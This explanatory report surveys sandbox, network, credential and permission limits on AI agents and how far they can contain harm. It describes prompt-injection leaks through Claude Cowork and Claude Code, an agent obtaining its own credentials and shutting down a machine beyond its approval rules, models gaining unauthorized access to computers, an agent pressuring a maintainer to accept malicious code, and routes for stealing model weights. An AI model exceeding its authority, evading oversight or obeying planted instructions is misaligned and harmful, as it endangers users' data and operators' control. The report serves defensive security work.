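This boundary has several gaps that a user could easily overlook. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Claude Code may also rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user, a classifier or an existing rule approves, and the most permissive mode requires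 no approval. A strict setting turns off these retries. The taxonomy gives Claude Code a 3 for isolation, but its scoring guide allows at most a 1 for any limit with such an escape hatch, so the 3 seems to fit only the strict setting.

A sandbox also can't protect the user before it starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers told Anthropic about three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before processing the project's settings.

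### Approvals and attention

Users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those requests may have been harmless, so the decline in users' attention is stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which works only if the user can follow what the agent is doing.

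Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the 84 percent fall in prompts, based on the company's internal use. Someone who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16 and could give each more thought. Neither this figure nor the approval rate measures how many harmful actions got through before or after the change, so the case for the sandbox rests on the limits it enforces without human supervision.

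Approval prompts also rely on the user to judge commands. Developers often can, but Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic decided they shouldn't have to. It gave Cowork a boundary that stays on and doesn't depend on users approving individual commands.

### Inside Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork runs the agent's code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The code can access only two of the host's folders, one that the user chooses to share and one that holds Claude's settings. Passwords and other credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

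Sharing a folder with the agent, also called mounting it, deliberately opens part of the boundary. Anthropic offers three modes. Read-only mode lets the agent read files but not change them, and read-write mode lets it change and delete them. The third mode allows writing but not deletion, which prevents a common accident, but the agent can still overwrite a file with useless content. In all three modes, the agent can read everything the user has shared. The software must also check where each path finally leads, because a path that appears to stay inside the folder may lead outside it. Companies can restrict which folders their employees may share.

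Changes to a shared folder outlast the virtual machine. The taxonomy's scoring guide warns that an agent may leave files there that other programs later run on the host with the user's full permissions. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from writing to configuration files, even inside the project folder, where they may otherwise write freely.

If an agent's code gains full administrative control inside a virtual machine, it can switch off the limits that the guest kernel enforces, but not those enforced from outside. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in Cowork, two of which operate outside the guest kernel and would remain in force. The company relies on those two for most of the protection, so it kept the other four simple. An operator assessing how well a virtual machine would withstand a capable attacker should therefore count only the limits that the guest cannot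 change.

Anthropic used to run Cowork's harness inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could exempt a particular command from the isolation. In Claude Code, a misleading prompt or a tired user's click can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's harness now runs on the host, so Claude can still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. But the harness is no longer confined, so a flaw in it could affect the host directly.

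Anthropic also moved local connector programs, which link the agent to other software on the computer, such as a database, out of the virtual machine. Some couldn't work from inside it, and they were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine changed. On the host, they are like any other program the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which to allow. The virtual machine doesn't limit what a connector does with its own access.

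Running an agent inside a virtual machine also prevents a company's security software from inspecting what it does there. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to it as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. The delay matters most for damage inside the shared folder, which the virtual machine doesn't prevent. The lack of visibility also makes it harder to learn how often an agent tries to escape, since a failed attempt inside the virtual machine may leave no trace that the company's own tools can detect.

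### Snapshots and rollback

Damage inside a sandbox is easier to accept if someone can reverse it. A snapshot records the sandbox's state at one moment, and a rollback restores that state. One common method keeps the original files read-only and writes every change to a separate layer, so discarding that layer undoes the changes.

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a task, so copying the full state before each one would be too slow. DeltaBox, a research system that Rashidi describes in his survey, saves only the differences between one state and the next. Saving or restoring a state then takes only a few milliseconds, so a harness can take a snapshot before every command.

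A transactional sandbox borrows an idea from databases, where a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. Rashidi reports that one such sandbox intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back successfully every time in its developers' own tests. Those results cover only the commands tested, and a harmful command that the system doesn't recognize as risky could run without triggering a rollback.

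YoloFS, another system in the survey, holds an agent's file changes in a staging area and uses snapshots to correct mistakes. Its developers had reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Staging lets a person examine the result of many steps at once, which is usually easier to judge than a series of commands.

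In the formula for expected loss, rollback lowers the damage a failure does inside the boundary, but only if someone notices the failure while a good snapshot still exists. Restoring that snapshot also discards any useful work done since it was taken. A shared folder needs its own snapshots, because restoring the virtual machine doesn't restore the host's files.

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes only in the systems it covers. Restoring the sandbox of Microsoft's agent would not have removed the screenshot from the stranger's server. A payment may be refundable and a deleted cloud record may have a backup, but these remedies depend on whoever runs the other system. A confidential message can't be made confidential again once someone has read it. A harness could hold all outgoing messages until a person had reviewed them. This would suit an agent that drafts letters, but an agent that needs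 a web service's reply to choose its next step would have to stop and wait for each review.

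## How network, credential and tool limits set an agent's authority

Most actions that a snapshot can't undo take effect on someone else's machine. To take them, an agent needs a network connection, a tool that can make the request and usually a credential. Together these set the agent's authority, meaning which services it can reach, in whose name it acts and what it can do there. An operator can restrict each of them without changing the model.

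### Default-deny egress

Under a default-deny rule, code in a sandbox can't reach any network destination unless someone has approved it. Engineers call the list of approved destinations an allowlist. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so all its traffic has to pass through a proxy. A connection then goes as follows:

1. The code asks the proxy for a destination, such as a site that hosts software libraries.
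2. The proxy looks for that destination on the allowlist.
3. If the destination is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. Otherwise it refuses, or the harness asks the user for permission.
4. The proxy records the attempt, so the operator can later see what the agent tried to reach.

The alternative is a denylist, which permits everything except what it lists. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists that projects on GitHub used to block dangerous commands. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent had gaps, depending on the kind of workaround the testers tried. The study covered only commands, but a denylist of network destinations has the same weakness. Forgetting to list a destination may lead to a leak with a denylist but only stops some of the work with an allowlist.

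An allowlist of destinations is still a coarse limit. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can usually detect which site the code is contacting but not what it is doing there. To allow downloads and block uploads, for example, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This gives the operator finer control, but it adds a more complicated program to the trusted computing base.

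### What an allowed destination permits

Anthropic learned how coarse an allowlist can be when an outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork needs to call Anthropic's own service to function, so that service was on its allowlist. A malicious file in the user's shared folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on the same service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the data left even though the virtual machine worked as intended.

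Anthropic concluded that each entry on the allowlist lets Claude use every function available at that destination. It had previously thought of the list as a set of places that Claude could safely contact. This makes popular services awkward to approve, because many accept content from one customer and show it to another. In Lampson's terms, the files left through a legitimate channel, which a stronger sandbox wouldn't have closed.

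Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine, which now rejects any request to Anthropic's service that doesn't carry the session's own token. The company put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) applies the same caution to every permitted channel, including the agent's connection to its model, which is hard to close because the agent stops working without it.

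### A harmful request from a deceived employee

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which the attacker's instructions came through a user. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This shows that one well-disguised request can work almost every time, but because all 25 runs used the same prompt, the result doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

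Anthropic's safeguards on the model rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had made the request, so a classifier looking for departures from the user's instructions would have found none. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. It considers limits in the environment the only defence that holds in this situation, because they apply regardless of who makes the request. A file rule would have kept the agent from reading the credentials, and egress control would have stopped it from sending them. A model could in principle refuse to send credentials to a stranger whoever asks, but this one failed in 24 of 25 runs, too often to be relied on.

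Egress control would have failed if the attacker had found a way to receive the credentials through an approved service. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox avoids that problem, but the agent still has to log in to the services it uses.

### Credential brokering

Credential brokering lets an agent use a credential without holding it. In one form, the code sends its request without the real secret, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the secret as the request leaves. In another, the code receives a short-lived token that permits only a few operations. Cowork's virtual machine gets such a token for each session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

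A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or someone revokes it. If a proxy adds the secret to the agent's requests, the agent holds no secret to steal, but an attacker who controls the agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy. In both cases, the harm an attacker can do depends on how narrow the permission is and how long it lasts. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that revokes an agent's permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it is finished.

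### The rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft combined these limits when it rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent. The first version kept the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code together on one machine. Microsoft had inherited this layout from coding assistants, which usually have a person watching. Its engineers changed the design because of four failures, none of which involved an attacker.

| Failure | What allowed it | Microsoft's response |
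|---|---|---|
| The agent replaced an expired login credential with one it had obtained itself | It could read the harness's code and store new credentials | The harness runs outside the agent's microVM, and a proxy handles logins |
| It uploaded a screenshot to an unknown service | The code had open access to the network | Default-deny egress |
| It found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | Tool results went straight to the model | A filter removes secrets it recognizes; still an internal pilot |
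| It shut down a virtual machine after an incomplete set of checks | It had the authority, and the approval rules didn't cover the route it took | A person approves every change; a more selective check is under development |

Microsoft now grants an agent authority for one request at a time. Suppose the agent needs to upload a change to a project on GitHub. The ordinary upload program asks for a credential but receives a meaningless string called a handle. When the request reaches the proxy, the proxy checks that the handle is unused and belongs to the current tool call, and that the request goes to the approved project and performs only the approved operation. If these checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential. The handle expires when the request is complete, and the real credential never enters the microVM.

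A handle for one project is much narrower than permission to use GitHub, because it doesn't work for any other project. But handles control only the operator's credentials, so they would not by themselves have prevented the Cowork leak, where the upload didn't use the victim's account. A proxy also has to reject credentials it didn't issue.

Handles also don't help the agent decide whether an authorized action is wise. At present the agent can read data on its own, needs approval for changes and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but too crude, because the same rule applies to restarting a test machine and shutting down a critical one. It is developing a check that will score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions will then proceed without approval. That should save work, but it replaces a fixed rule with a judgement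 that can be wrong.

When several people share an agent, someone with few permissions might also gain authority by persuading the agent to use its own permissions, or by planting something in its memory that affects a later session with an administrator. Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to determine which tools the agent has, which memories it can read or change, and which credentials the proxy may supply. The agent can never have more authority than its caller, though the environment can give it less.

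Microsoft's engineers still find gaps. An action they had blocked in one tool was available through another route, and an outside tool could gain new functions after approval without anyone noticing. Both gaps violate Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the reference monitor. Microsoft does not report how many harmful actions the new design has stopped or how many tasks it has prevented.

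### Reaching a service and acting on a record

CoSAI describes a case in which narrower network access would not have helped. A consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user. It had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, but the service didn't check who owned a reservation before cancelling it. The agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked.

The agent could do this without escaping from anything because its permission specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could cancel. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. At the gym, the agent might be allowed to cancel only its own user's reservations, and only before the class starts. If the agent passes part of its task to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first.

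Such a rule can be hard to enforce from outside the service. Microsoft's proxy can limit a request to one GitHub project because the project's name is in the web address. But a reservation number usually doesn't include the owner's identity, which is recorded only in the gym's database. The gym is therefore best placed to check who owns a reservation, but in this case it hadn't. An operator who doesn't trust the gym could have the harness keep a list of reservations made for its user and refuse to cancel any others, but would need a similar rule for every such service.

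### Meta's Rule of Two

Detailed permissions take time to write, so some designers start with a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and advises that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

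If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. For example, an assistant could read strangers' messages and the user's private calendar but could not send a reply on its own.

The rule resembles Willison's warning against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the lethal trifecta. He also cites a stricter principle in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

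An operator can apply the Rule of Two without measuring how often the model falls for an attack. But an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Microsoft's agent shut down the virtual machine without any hostile input. The operator also has to decide whether text that a user pastes from an email is trusted. If text from the user counts as trusted, the session with Anthropic's deceived employee had only two of the properties, and the rule would have allowed it to run. The rule also requires human approval for much useful work, since an assistant that answers email normally needs all three properties.

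### How CaMeL separates actions from data

CaMeL lets an agent combine the three properties but prevents untrusted text from determining its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models. Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

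1. A privileged model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address.
4. The interpreter stores both values without showing them to the privileged model.
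5. It fetches the document and checks a written policy before sending it to the address.

The program fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions (the control flow). An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the notes. But it can affect the values that pass from one step to the next (the data flow). The quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the document to the wrong person. Willison's original design had this weakness.

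CaMeL addresses this by labelling data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one recording where a value came from and the other who may read it. Any value computed from labelled data inherits its labels. When the interpreter is about to send the document, the labels show that the address came from the notes. Unless the policy allows that recipient to have the document, the interpreter can refuse to send it or ask the user.

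The data is therefore only as safe as the policy, which somebody has to write and maintain. A loose policy will still let the agent send the document to the attacker, while a strict one will require the user to confirm Bob's real address if it appears nowhere else. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and the risk that users will tire of the questions and approve everything. The policies are also applied to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a check of the whole program before it starts, which can reject a plan that lacks a required approval.

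### What CaMeL costs

A system that refused to do anything would stop every attack, so security results need to be read alongside a measure of usefulness. CaMeL is usually tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some of the content contains planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL effectively solved it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later run of their published software in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, so 29 may underestimate what CaMeL can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's original loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

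Some of the loss comes from CaMeL's programming language, which doesn't let programs define their own functions (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). A more basic problem is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it can't read the email. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents are especially vulnerable to planted instructions in tasks of this kind, so some of the tasks CaMeL can't do are also among the most dangerous to allow.

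Planning is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average program contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. This version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Planted instructions couldn't add actions, but false content on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. Policies on data are little help here, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

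CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent passed text it had handled as untrusted data to another, which received it as part of its instructions and sent job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers then added a separate channel for untrusted data, so that the receiving agent also treats it as untrusted. On their benchmark, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate copy for each agent and none with the new channel. The channel made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

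### Parallax and the quality of the check

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates deciding from acting in another way. The process that runs the model has no access to files, the network or a command line. It can only propose actions to a second process, which checks them and carries out those it approves. Microsoft's system confines the code that the model writes but trusts the part that runs the model, whereas Parallax confines that part too.

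Parallax starts its checks with fixed rules. If these are inconclusive, it turns to pattern matching together with a trained classifier, then to a separate language model and finally to a person. It also labels sensitive data and saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it.

Fokou tested Parallax's check by bypassing the agent's model and submitting 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions directly. The default settings blocked 277 of the harmful actions, or 98.9 percent, and none of the legitimate ones. The strictest settings blocked all the harmful actions but also 18 of the legitimate ones, or 36 percent. Because the test included only 50 legitimate actions, the true rate at which the default settings block legitimate actions could still be as high as about 6 percent. Fokou designed both the system and the test, and he added rules after early runs exposed gaps, so Parallax may do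 worse against new attacks.

The separation ensures that every proposed action goes through the check, but the check can still be wrong. Fixed rules settled only 43 of the harmful cases, while the stage with the classifier settled 163, the language model 73 and a person one. Fokou counts the classifier's stage as deterministic because the model can't alter it, but the classifier can still misjudge an action, as Claude Code's can. All three attacks that got through the default settings succeeded because the language model misjudged them. Much of Parallax's measured protection therefore comes from model-level safety, applied in a check the agent can't avoid.

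### Isolation between apps and at the web request

Other designs put the limit between the agent's tools. IsolateGPT, which Rashidi covers in his survey, separates third-party apps much as a phone does. Apps can interact with each other only through a defined interface and with permission, so a malicious travel app can't simply read what a banking app has retrieved. Rashidi reports that in its developers' tests, this protected against data theft and compromised apps and added less than 30 percent overhead on most queries.

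ceLLMate, another system in the survey, applies its rules to the requests that a browser sends to websites. An agent can click a button in many ways, and the button's label may be misleading, but an order or a payment takes effect only when a request reaches the site. A rule could therefore let the agent read a shop's pages and block the request that places an order. It would be harder to write a rule for the gym, where a request to cancel a stranger's reservation may look just like a request to cancel the user's own. Foerster and colleagues consider ceLLMate a natural fit for agents that work in a browser but difficult to extend to those that control a whole desktop, because actions in ordinary desktop programs don't all pass through a common channel where software could check them.

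## Which capabilities an environment can bound and which it cannot

Environment-level controls can limit a harm only if it has to pass a point that the operator's software controls, and the software can recognize it there by something simple, such as a file path, a destination, a sum of money or an amount of data. For example, software that checks web requests can stop an agent from buying anything in an online shop. But the agent can still give its user bad advice about what to buy, because the advice arrives as text and the user places the order.

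The table sorts capabilities by these two conditions. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, made on the assumption that the boundary holds.

| Capability | Limit that bounds it | What remains possible | How sure the bound is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or stealing files | Access to listed folders only; egress control | Damage to shared files; theft through an approved service | Strong for everything outside the shared folders |
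| Lasting changes to a machine | A virtual machine that the operator discards after use | Harmful files left in a shared folder | Strong |
| Use of computing power | Caps on processor time and memory | Waste up to the cap | Strong |
| Spending | An account with a hard limit | Loss up to the limit | Strong if the provider enforces the limit immediately |
| Copying model weights out | A cap on outgoing data | Slow theft | Strong while the weights are very large compared with the cap |
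| Messages between agents | Separate sandboxes with nothing shared | Messages through services that several agents use; hidden channels | Strong for open channels, weaker for hidden ones |
| Attacks on other computers | Egress control | Attacks on approved destinations | Strong without a network, partial with one |
| Actions inside a permitted service | Narrow credentials; checks on each request | Harmful actions that look like permitted ones | Partial |
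| Dangerous knowledge in an answer | Limits on who may use the model | Anything the model tells a permitted user | Weak |
| Persuasion | Limits on whom the agent may contact, and how much and how fast it writes | Persuading the people it is there to talk to | Weak |
| Bad advice | None inside the sandbox | Any mistake the user acts on | Weak |
| Flawed or sabotaged code that runs elsewhere | None inside the sandbox | Any flaw that reviewers and tests miss | Weak |

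### Limits that only have to count

The strong limits are simple for software to enforce. For example, the host can measure how much processor time an agent's code has used and stop it at the cap, whether the code is stuck in a loop or an attacker is using it.

Spending is similar, although another company usually keeps the count. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts separate from the live product, with strict spending limits. A thief who steals a credential with a $50 limit can spend at most $50, as long as the provider blocks further spending at that point and doesn't just send a warning. An operator who gives 200 agents $50 each could lose up to $10,000.

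Messages between agents are harder to count because agents often share a service that nobody thinks of as a message channel. After the exercise in which an employee was tricked into running a malicious prompt, staff at Anthropic posted the prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent with permission to post in Slack could have reached the other agents the same way.

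### The bandwidth limit on weight theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Because the weights are very large files, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) suggested capping the total data that leaves the servers where a model runs. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker who had completely taken over those servers couldn't get the weights out, while customers could still use the model.

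In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls introduced with Claude Opus 4. Security systems detect unusually heavy traffic and can block it. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. In a longer report on the same measures, it called the control experimental and said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The limit was still in use in February 2026, when Anthropic claimed only that it makes theft slower and easier to detect. The controls introduced with Claude Opus 4 were not designed to stop nation-state attackers or insiders with access to the weights.

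A cap on outgoing traffic can't fall below what customers need, and a thief may hide stolen model weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to limit how much can be hidden. A separate, trusted server recomputes the model's answers and checks whether the model would have been likely to produce them. A thief who wants to go unnoticed must then stay close to the genuine answers, which leaves little room for hidden data. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the share of traffic a thief could use to less than 0.5 percent. For a one-terabyte model, the paper estimates that this would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

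In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that compressing a model's weights 16 to 100 times could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. They demonstrated 16-fold compression on a small model with little loss of performance, but their evidence for the higher figures is less direct.

The time needed is

T = M / (c · R)

where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller compression makes them, and R is the amount of data the thief can hide in a day. If the defender has the same chance q of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − q)^T. The next table combines the two studies' figures with an invented q of 1 percent.

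| Situation | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| No check on answers | 1 | 99% |
| Answers checked | 200 | 13% |
| Answers checked, weights compressed 16 times | 12.5 | 88% |
| Answers checked, weights compressed 100 times | 2 | 98% |

The combination is rough, because a one-terabyte model may already be in a compact format. But it shows that the limit mainly delays theft, and the delay helps little unless someone is watching for the theft. Theft that takes years may not matter, though, since the model could be obsolete by then.

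A bandwidth limit also doesn't protect small secrets, because a password or the most damaging sentence in a confidential file fits in one line of text.

### Other computers and permitted services

A sandbox with no network connection prevents attacks on other computers about as firmly as it protects files. But most agents need some connection, and each approved destination is a computer they might attack.

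Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached systems they should have left alone. In three, an outside company had misconfigured a test environment, which gave the models internet access, and they gained unauthorized access to real computers. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. The testers had intentionally turned off the models' safeguards against hacking in all four cases. A correctly configured boundary would have prevented the first three incidents. To prevent the fourth, the testers would have had to narrow or withdraw access they had chosen to give.

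Inside a permitted service, the problem is usually one of authority, as in CoSAI's example of the cancelled gym reservation.

### Harm carried by an answer

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement covers both the theft of model weights and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company limits bandwidth to guard against theft, but for weapons help it relies on classifiers that read the model's inputs and outputs. An answer that helps someone make a weapon may be no longer than a recipe, and it reaches the user the same way as any other answer, so software has to judge its meaning to stop it. The classifiers are therefore model-level safety. Anthropic expected people to find new ways around them and acknowledged that they might sometimes block legitimate questions.

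The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a later incident in which a few contractors obtained a credential that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Claude Mythos Preview running without classifiers to block dangerous biological content. The contractors didn't take any weights, reach customer data or breach the company's core networks, but the security boundaries that protected these did not limit the model's output.

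Bad advice is even harder to filter because the filter has no forbidden subject to look for. A message recommending the wrong dose of a medicine looks much like one recommending the right dose, and the person who asked may not be able to tell them apart.

Persuasion is the best measured of these harms. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control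 group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI needed only a text conversation, so limits on files or credentials would have made no difference.

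One part of the study tested something close to an environment-level control. The researchers slowed the AI to human speed and instructed it to write messages of human length, which came to about 50 words every 90 seconds. The debaters had already practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points but tied with the restricted one.

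A harness could limit the length and speed of a model's output, whatever the model generates. But an AI under such limits was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters, and an assistant that wrote so little would be useless for much other work.

Listeners don't reliably catch false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

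Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also all agreed to a fairly long text conversation with a stranger, which few people do outside a study. If one conversation has little lasting effect, then how many people an agent can contact, and how often, matters more, and an environment can limit both.

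### A patch that a developer merges

Code can do harm far from the sandbox where an agent wrote it. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to make its checkout page faster:

1. The agent works in a microVM with a copy of the shop's code. It has no customer data and no credentials for the live shop.
2. It changes the code and runs the tests. The worst it can do here is ruin the copy.
3. It submits a patch, which is a proposed set of changes. Its credential allows it to propose changes but not to accept them.
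4. A developer reads the patch and merges it into the shop's code. **This is where the harm leaves the sandbox, with human approval.**
5. The shop's own systems install the new code on the live servers.
6. The code runs with the shop's access to addresses and payments.

To save time, an agent working in a sandbox might remove a step that checks whether an order belongs to the customer viewing it. If the tests don't cover that step and the developer misses the change, customers will be able to read each other's addresses. Counting escapes from the sandbox would not reveal this problem, because the data is exposed by the agent's code, which has access to it even though the agent never did.

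Deliberate sabotage can take the same route. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes hidden backdoors in code among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. A sabotaging agent would also try to make the flaw hard to spot, and agents often write the description that the reviewer reads first.

An agent may even pressure the reviewer. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person in charge.

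### The authority a task needs

The shop couldn't have prevented the flaw by stopping the agent from proposing code, because proposing code was the task. An agent can finish a task only if its environment permits every action the task needs. Even an environment that permits nothing else still permits any of those actions that are harmful.

In practice, P is usually larger than T, because the software that enforces the boundary has to treat actions it can't distinguish the same way. If it can't distinguish the user's gym reservation from a stranger's, for example, it has to allow both cancellations or block both. Even perfect records of who owns each reservation wouldn't show whether the user will regret cancelling one.

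Closing a gap may therefore mean giving up something useful. Willison (2025) discussed a connector for Atlassian's software that could read both private data and strangers' reports, and post public replies. He recommended requiring a person's approval for any reply an attacker could see. This would make leaks less likely, but the agent could no longer answer the public on its own. Willison (2026) reported that a malicious website had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping Claude's web tool from following links in the pages it fetched, although following such links is an ordinary part of research.

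How much a restriction limits an agent's usefulness depends on the task. An agent that writes sales reports can do its whole job with read-only access to the sales database, but one that corrects errors in the database needs to be able to change it. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that changes live data. Read-only access prevents the agent from damaging the records, though it could still leak them.

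### Moving the boundary further out

The shop could reply that it never meant the sandbox to be its only boundary. It can also have someone review the patch more carefully, release it to a few customers first, and limit what the new code may do in the live system. Each of these steps can catch harm that has left the sandbox.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patches are flawed, and that a flaw causes a loss of 10,000 units if it reaches every customer. Without any review, the expected loss is 100,000. If reviewers catch eight of the ten flaws, it falls to 20,000. The shop then starts releasing each patch to 5 percent of its customers first. Three-quarters of the remaining flaws show up at this stage and cause a loss of 500 units each, which brings the expected loss down to 5,750.

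These invented figures assume that the flaws in the agent's patch are accidental. If the agent hides them well enough that reviewers catch only half, and none takes effect until the patch reaches every customer, the expected loss is 50,000. Review and staged release work much better when the model isn't trying to defeat them.

Both also take time. At half an hour per patch, the reviews would take 500 hours of developers' work. Staged release delays every patch, including urgent security repairs, and the first customers to receive a patch take the risk for the others. In 2025, Anthropic began requiring additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. To keep up the pace, it used Claude to help review routine changes, and it reported no significant slowdown. But any part of the review that a model takes over depends on the model's judgement again.

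Limits on the receiving system can be firmer. The shop's database could release each order only to the customer who placed it, which would have stopped the leak even though the developer missed the flaw. Engineers would have to build and maintain this rule, with exceptions for staff who handle refunds or deliveries. But the checkout code has to be able to charge customers, so a patch could still charge them the wrong amount.

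The operator can add such limits only to systems it controls. Code in an open-source project may run on the machines of people the operator doesn't know, and an agent's advice goes to a person rather than a system. A bank's daily transfer limit caps what a customer loses by following bad advice, but it also delays someone who is paying the deposit on a house.

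## What can be proved about containment

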